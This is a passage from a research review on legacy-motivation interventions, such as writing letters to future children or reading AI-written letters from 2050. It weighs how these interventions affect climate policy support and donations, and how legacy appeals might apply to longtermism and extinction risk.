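The letter writers may have planted fewer trees because they ran out of patience. The interventions that reduced tree planting were also the ones that took longest, while the control group had to spend only ten seconds on its passage. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for time, five interventions increased tree planting, but the letter was not among them. There was also limited room for improvement, since 53% of the control group planted the maximum of eight trees. The result is discouraging, but it doesn't show that the letter makes people less willing to act in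 general, since someone who is tired of a survey might still donate money.

Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues (2026) dealt with some of these problems in *A megastudy of behavioral interventions*. They tested 17 interventions on 31,324 Americans and included the letter as a benchmark because it had done well before. This time the instructions explicitly asked people to describe the personal legacy they wanted to build. The control group watched a five-minute video about tying knots, so it also spent time on a task.

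The letter increased financial advocacy, which combined a real donation with a commitment to move money out of banks that fund fossil fuels. It also increased commitments to fly less and eat less beef. It did not increase political advocacy, such as signing petitions and writing to representatives. An apparent effect on public awareness advocacy, such as joining a climate march or sharing a video, was no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

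Across the 63 countries, the letter increased stated support for climate policies more than any other intervention, but in the U.S. trial it did not lead people to press for such policies. It did increase financial advocacy, which suggests it can influence decisions about money. But the donation was only part of that measure, and the most effective intervention for donations alone was an appeal to keep America's natural world pure and sacred.

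Two weeks later, the researchers found no difference between the control group and any other group. Only about a quarter of the participants returned, which was too few to show whether the effects had faded.

A separate American tournament measured intentions to act. After critics worried that such interventions might backfire, Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed its data in *Reply to Loh and Ren* and found no sign of backfiring. The letter was one of the leading interventions, and it increased intentions even among very conservative participants. Its estimated effect was close to zero among people who doubted climate change, but few of them took part, and the effect was not significantly different from that among believers. In Goldwert's study, the letter increased financial advocacy among Democrats more than any other intervention did. The two studies measured different outcomes,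 so it is still hard to say which political audience responds best.

### Letters from the future

Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, used letters from the future instead of letters to it. They asked American parents to read about two versions of 2050, one in which the public had supported climate policies and one in which it had rejected them. Some parents read a factual report. Others read letters that the language model GPT-4 wrote in the voice of a stranger living in 2050 or of their own child as an adult. For the child's letters, the model used details such as the child's name and location.

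The main analysis covered the 1,654 parents who read both versions. Both kinds of letter made them feel more empathy with people living in 2050, but neither had a detectable effect on support for a package of climate policies or on whether they donated a 50-cent bonus. A letter from a parent's own child was no more effective than one from a stranger.

Parents who felt more empathy were more likely to support the policies. If empathy caused that support, the extra empathy produced by the letters should have raised support by about 0.3 points on a seven-point scale. The observed effects on support were almost exactly zero, and their confidence intervals exclude an increase that large. Either empathy matters less than the correlation suggests, or something else about the letters canceled its effect. Pessimism may have done so, because parents who read the letters thought the good future was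 less likely than parents who read the report did.

The donation result is less conclusive. The same calculation predicts an increase of about 3 percentage points, and the letters produced increases of 3 and 4 points. Neither increase was statistically significant, but the true effect could be as large as 9 or 10 points. A larger study might find that empathy increases small donations.

### Separating legacy from empathy

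The tasks in these trials draw on different motives:

| Study | Task | What it asks people to think about | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zaval and colleagues | Writing an essay | Being remembered, having a positive impact | Wrote nothing |
| Hurlstone and colleagues | Reading three messages | Death, power, past sacrifices, being remembered | Read no messages |
| Paek and colleagues | Writing a short reflection | Having a lasting impact | Other writing tasks, or none |
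| Vlasceanu and colleagues | Writing to a child | A particular child, one's own climate efforts, being remembered | Read part of a novel |
| Goldwert and colleagues | Writing to a child | The same, with an explicit mention of legacy | Watched a video about knots |
| Powdthavee and colleagues | Reading letters from 2050 | Life in the future, empathy with people living then | Read a factual report |

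The wish to be remembered well is only one possible reason the letter to a child succeeded. Writing the letter also encourages people to feel affinity with someone who will live in the future, and it makes them list their own efforts for the climate, after which opposing climate policies might feel inconsistent. It also raises the subject of climate change, which the control groups' novel and video did not.

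The trial of AI-written letters does not separate these influences, even though the letters increased empathy without asking anyone about legacy and failed to change support for policy. Its control group read about the same two climate futures, so it tested whether a personal story works better than a report. In the trial where people wrote letters to children, the control material had nothing to do with climate change. Reading is also more passive than writing. A fair comparison would have everyone write to the same child about climate change and ask only half of them to say how they want to be remembered.

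Paek and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of thinking about legacy, because they compare a legacy task with other kinds of self-reflection. The 2015 essay experiment had the advantage of asking about legacy in general before measuring donations to an environmental charity, so the prompt did not itself argue for the cause. None of the later trials directly replicates that experiment, since each changed the task, the outcome or both. Powdthavee and colleagues mention some further support from a 2023 experiment by Syropoulos, Markowitz and two others, in which writing a letter to one's future child increased both concern with legacy and donations to environmental causes.

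### Stated concern and costly action

The larger trials changed what people said more reliably than what they did. Writing letters to children made people more supportive of climate policies but did not make them plant more trees or press their representatives to act. AI-written letters increased empathy but had no detectable effect on donations. Moving a slider toward "support" takes no effort, and someone who has just written a warm letter to a child may feel some pressure to do so.

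However, the size of the sacrifice does not explain the pattern by itself. Players in the climate game were asked to make the largest sacrifice, and the effect was one of the largest, though the study had only a few groups and no proper control. The letter also increased financial advocacy among more than 30,000 Americans. Legacy prompts may affect gifts of money more than effort at the end of a survey, or they may affect both so slightly that only some studies would detect the effect.

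Another possibility is that people need to believe their action will achieve something, as Zaval and colleagues suggested. In the American megastudy, the intervention that most increased public and political advocacy described successful climate campaigns and the emotional rewards of taking part. Further analysis suggested that it worked mainly by strengthening people's belief that they could make a difference. Writing a letter to a child gives people no evidence that their efforts will succeed. Adding such evidence to the exercise would test whether its absence explains why the letter changes opinions more easily than it changes political action.

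## Applying the findings to the far future and human extinction: 2019 to 2026

Most trials of legacy prompts covered only the next few decades. Longtermism is the view that protecting people who may live thousands or even millions of years from now is a key moral priority. Longtermists worry especially about existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's potential, because such a catastrophe would affect everyone who might have lived afterwards.

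Future people cannot reward anyone for protecting them, so arguments for doing so usually rest on moral duty. The legacy motive adds a reason based on what living people want, without requiring them to accept a theory about the value of future lives. It also seems to suit long time scales, since helping humanity survive would be about as lasting an effect as anyone could have.

This argument assumes that people care about the far future and see extinction as a special kind of loss. The evidence for both assumptions is mixed.

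### Whether extinction seems uniquely bad

The philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only the second war prevents all future generations from existing.

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked about 2,500 people in Britain and the United States to make a similar comparison, between a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity and one that kills everyone. Most people ranked extinction as the worst outcome but thought the first 80% of deaths made more difference than the last 20%. The researchers described this as not finding extinction "uniquely bad."

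More people found extinction uniquely bad when the victims were zebras, or when the catastrophe sterilized people instead of killing them. Asking participants to consider the long-term consequences had a similar effect. When told that humanity would otherwise have an extremely good future, a majority found extinction uniquely bad. The researchers concluded that people usually focus on the immediate deaths and suffering.

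A legacy prompt also directs attention beyond the present, so it might change these judgments. But the instructions that worked in this study were about the future of humanity, while someone considering their legacy may think mainly about their children or career. Pessimism could also weaken the effect, since the prospect of a very good future influenced participants' judgments so much. Participants only had to judge the outcomes, without giving anything up to prevent them.

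### Concern for people thousands of years away

*The psychology of existential risk* (2019), from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks, leaves open whether people think about the long-term future with a different mindset because it feels so distant. Later surveys suggest that the answer depends on how researchers ask the question.

Syropoulos, Law and colleagues (2025) ran eight studies with 6,866 people to measure concern for future generations. In one, 903 people rated their agreement with seven statements, such as that there are things we can do to improve the long-term future, for generations living 100, 500, 1,000 and 10,000 years from now. People who rated the 100-year period first gave it an average of 6.10 out of 7, but averaged 5.52 when they later rated the 10,000-year period. Those who rated the 10,000-year period first gave it 6.05, so distance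 reduced concern only when people had a nearer period to compare it with.

Real decisions usually involve that comparison, because money spent on the far future can't be spent on anything else. When the researchers showed four periods side by side, from 1,000 to 1,000,000 years ahead, agreement fell with each more distant period. About 20% of participants still expressed high concern for all four. The researchers call this "impartial intergenerational beneficence," although agreeing with a statement involves none of the sacrifice that Wade-Benzoni's term requires. A later summary gives a range of 3 to 20% across studies.

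General support for future generations is much more common. Syropoulos and colleagues reanalyzed surveys of 109,513 Europeans conducted between 2009 and 2011. Majorities in 33 of 34 countries agreed that reforms should benefit future generations even if that meant some sacrifices now. Respondents were not told how large the sacrifices would be or how far into the future the benefits would reach.

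People who care about their legacy tend to care more about the far future. In one of the 2025 studies, with 542 participants, the correlation was .36, so the two attitudes shared about 13% of their variation. Participants read a short explanation of longtermism and could then express interest in it, ask for a newsletter, enter a draw for a book or say they would give 10% of their income to future-oriented charities. With the other measures held constant, legacy concern predicted interest in longtermism slightly better than concern for future generations did (standardized coefficients of 0.35 and 0.27). Legacy concern also predicted the other three responses, while the effect of concern for future generations was no longer significant. In a larger repeat of the study, concern for future generations did predict those responses.

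These results are encouraging for anyone who wants to recruit people to longtermism through their wish for a legacy. But they are correlations, and some people may simply agree with statements and accept offers that sound worthy.

The link with extinction threats is less direct. Syropoulos, Law and Young (2024) report that people who endorse longtermist principles have stronger legacy motivation and more awareness of extinction threats. In the survey of 903 people, those who cared more about future generations also worried more about particular threats, but the correlations varied widely:

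| Extinction threat | Correlation with concern for future generations |
|---|---|
| Climate change | .41 to .50 |
| Global pandemics | .25 to .28 |
| Nuclear war | .23 to .25 |
| Asteroids and meteors | .11 to .17 |
| Volcanoes | .07 to .14 |

The strongest correlation is with climate change, which already harms people today, so much of the pattern could reflect ordinary environmental concern. The researchers also asked about artificial general intelligence but left it out of the correlations they discuss in the article.

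*Toward a psychology of intergenerational futures thinking* comes closer to measuring behavior. It followed people for 12 months and found that those with stronger legacy motivation reported giving more to charity and taking more collective action for future generations. But the donations were to charities in general, and the behavior was self-reported. Legacy motivation also stayed stable over the year, which makes it useful for predicting who will act but raises doubts about how much a short prompt can change it.

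### Contributing and being remembered

If humanity dies out, nobody will be left to remember anyone, so it matters whether people want to be remembered or to have made a difference. Manalili, Law and colleagues measured the two wishes separately in three surveys of 1,940 Americans, reported in *The Motivation to Protect Future Generations as a Source of Meaning* (2025). One statement about contribution was "I want my life to impact others in a positive way," and one about reputation was "I don't want my life to be forgotten."

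People with high concern for all future generations scored higher on both the contribution and reputation motives, but the difference was larger for contribution (*d* = 0.64, against 0.33 for reputation, in the second survey). The main outcome was participants' own well-being. Those who wanted to contribute reported more meaning in life, a more consistent link than the one for reputation. A sense of meaning might sustain people whose work brings no public recognition. But the surveys did not measure whether anyone helped future generations, and people who already find their lives meaningful may have more attention to spare for others.

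In ISSEP's *Stylianos Syropoulos on legacy motivations*, an interview for a society of existential psychologists, Syropoulos says people with strong reputation motives were mostly interested in displaying their good deeds, while those who wanted to have an impact actually cared about improving the world. If so, a campaign about extinction should ask people what they want to contribute. A wish for reputation may even work against the cause, since observers in research cited by Manalili and colleagues saw people who put distant others first as less trustworthy.

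The two motives are hard to separate in practice. Their correlation was .73 in the first survey, so people who have one usually have the other. The essay and letter tasks in earlier trials encouraged both, so the results cannot show which one mattered.

### Appeals to responsibility

Law, Young and Syropoulos (2025), in *Cultivating multigenerational moral expansion*, provide experimental evidence about distant generations, although their appeals concerned responsibility instead of legacy. Across three experiments with 8,775 people, they tested two exercises:

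- In the broken-glass exercise, adapted from the philosopher William MacAskill, participants imagined dropping a bottle on a forest path just before a child came along. They then read that it should make no difference whether the child cuts herself in a week or in a century, and wrote about what they could do for future people.
- In the committee exercise, participants imagined leading a government committee for future generations and wrote a speech about its goals.

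The control group did neither. In the first experiment, participants placed people and things in their "moral circle," where those at the center deserve the most concern. The future people among them would live between 100 and 100,000 years from now. The other two experiments forced participants to choose by giving them only 100 points of moral concern to distribute.

| Participants | Measure | Effect of broken-glass exercise (*d*) | Effect of committee exercise (*d*) |
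|---|---|---|---|
| 1,582 Americans | Place in the moral circle | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| 1,588 Americans | Share of 100 points | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| 5,605 people in five other countries | Share of 100 points | 0.11 | Not tested |

All these effects are statistically significant, but the last is very small. Without the exercise, participants in Argentina, Australia, the Philippines, South Africa and the United Kingdom averaged about 70 out of 100 in their agreement with statements of concern for future generations, but gave future generations only about 10 of their 100 points. The exercise raised the agreement score by 6 and the allocation by 1. The allocation also covered people living within the next century, so the extra point may have gone to participants' grandchildren. Only the first experiment shows more concern for a group made up mostly of very distant people.

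The extra points came from family, friends and acquaintances. Strangers and people in need did not lose a significant number of points, which is some reassurance for critics who fear that longtermism will divert concern from those suffering today.

The exercises state that future people matter equally and then ask how much future people matter, so they may have influenced what participants thought they ought to say. Law and colleagues consider this unlikely to explain the results, partly because similar exercises have increased donations. Also, only 28% of the people who finished the first experiment had done the committee exercise, when random assignment should have produced about a third. If those who cared least about the future were more likely to give up on the speech, the remaining group would look more concerned even if the exercise had no effect.

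*The case for longtermism* (Syropoulos, Law and Young, 2024) reports a separate experiment that tested four exercises with 2,135 people and measured donations. Two of the exercises were versions of the broken-glass and committee tasks, and a third asked participants to write from the year 2500 about the risks that people today should prevent. All four made people feel more responsible for distant generations, with effects from 0.30 to 0.63. Only the broken-glass exercise increased donations to a tree-planting charity, with an effect of 0.14, or about 45 cents out of a possible $10. That result (*p* = .028) would not be statistically significant after a standard correction for testing four exercises.

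None of the researchers who ran these experiments asked people about their legacy and then measured what they would do to prevent extinction or reduce the risks from AI. The nearest measure is one of the seven statements in the scale of concern for future generations, which says that it is important to reduce extinction risks and promote sustainable development. Someone could agree with it because they care about only one of those goals. A better test would give people a legacy prompt or another reflective writing task, then let them divide real money between preventing extinction and a cause with more immediate benefits.

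### Does the legacy motive fit extinction?

A legacy normally needs someone to receive it. People who fail to prevent extinction will have no successors to blame them, so the fear of leaving a bad legacy may motivate them less than it does with debt or toxic waste. The earlier finding that people are more generous when successors may receive nothing does not resolve this problem, because the successors in those experiments would still exist. The best reply is that preventing extinction leaves a legacy to everyone born later. But nobody may ever know which precaution prevented a disaster, so this reply works better for people who want to contribute than for people who want credit.

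Each person's contribution to preventing extinction is also tiny. Suppose a million people together lower the chance of extinction by one percentage point. On average, each lowers it by one in 100 million, which, with 8 billion people alive, is equivalent to saving 80 lives, even without counting future generations. Most people would consider that a magnificent legacy. But there is a 99% chance that the work of all million people made no difference to whether humanity survived, and none of them can point to anyone they saved, whereas a donor who funds a scholarship can meet the student. Law and colleagues suggest that people may favor near-term problems partly because they prefer more certain outcomes, which is not obviously irrational.

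People might instead take pride in a visible step toward safety, such as a treaty or a new way to detect pandemics. This would also give them the sense of control that seemed to matter in the essay experiments. But they might choose whichever step looks most impressive.

Reducing extinction risk also requires cooperation, because one laboratory's careful handling of dangerous viruses cannot protect the world from another's carelessness. Wade-Benzoni and Tost describe such problems as two-level games. In political science, the term refers to negotiations in which a diplomat must reach an agreement abroad and then get it approved at home. In their version, a person first decides how much the present generation should give up for later ones, and then has to persuade enough contemporaries to join in.

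They also give some reasons for optimism. In a 1986 experiment by Kramer and Brewer, people took less from a shared resource when they learned that other members of their group were taking too much. Powerful participants can also change what others do. Small fishing companies, for example, have more reason to cut their catch if the largest companies do, and may see restraint as pointless if the largest refuse. This suggests directing legacy appeals at heads of government and company executives, who each have enough influence to leave a recognizable legacy.

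But leaders may not want a legacy of reducing the risk of extinction. Wade-Benzoni and Tost argue that people build legacies through achievements that express their values or through ties to people they care about. Neither approach reliably addresses the greatest need. A president might hope to be remembered for winning an arms race that makes extinction more likely. In the study of 542 people, legacy concern correlated .47 with a willingness to help people regardless of social distance, but only .19 with a focus on doing the most good with available resources.

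A prompt can partly correct for this by naming the cause, and legacy prompts have led people to shift imaginary inheritances from their families to collective causes. Loyalty to family or country is also compatible with preventing extinction, since extinction would destroy both. That argument may persuade more people than one about strangers living a million years from now.

In *The case for longtermism*, Syropoulos and colleagues class AI among the threats likely to harm future generations most. But if AI becomes dangerous within a few decades, as many researchers expect, many of the people now making decisions about it will still be alive to face the consequences, so the choice becomes partly an ordinary social dilemma.

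This should help, since people discount near dangers less and have their own lives to protect. But self-interest alone gives individuals little reason to act. Someone who lowers the risk by one in 100 million barely changes their own chance of survival, and nearly all the benefit goes to other people, including those not yet born. The wish to have contributed could still motivate people, though appealing to their children's safety might work just as well without mentioning legacy.
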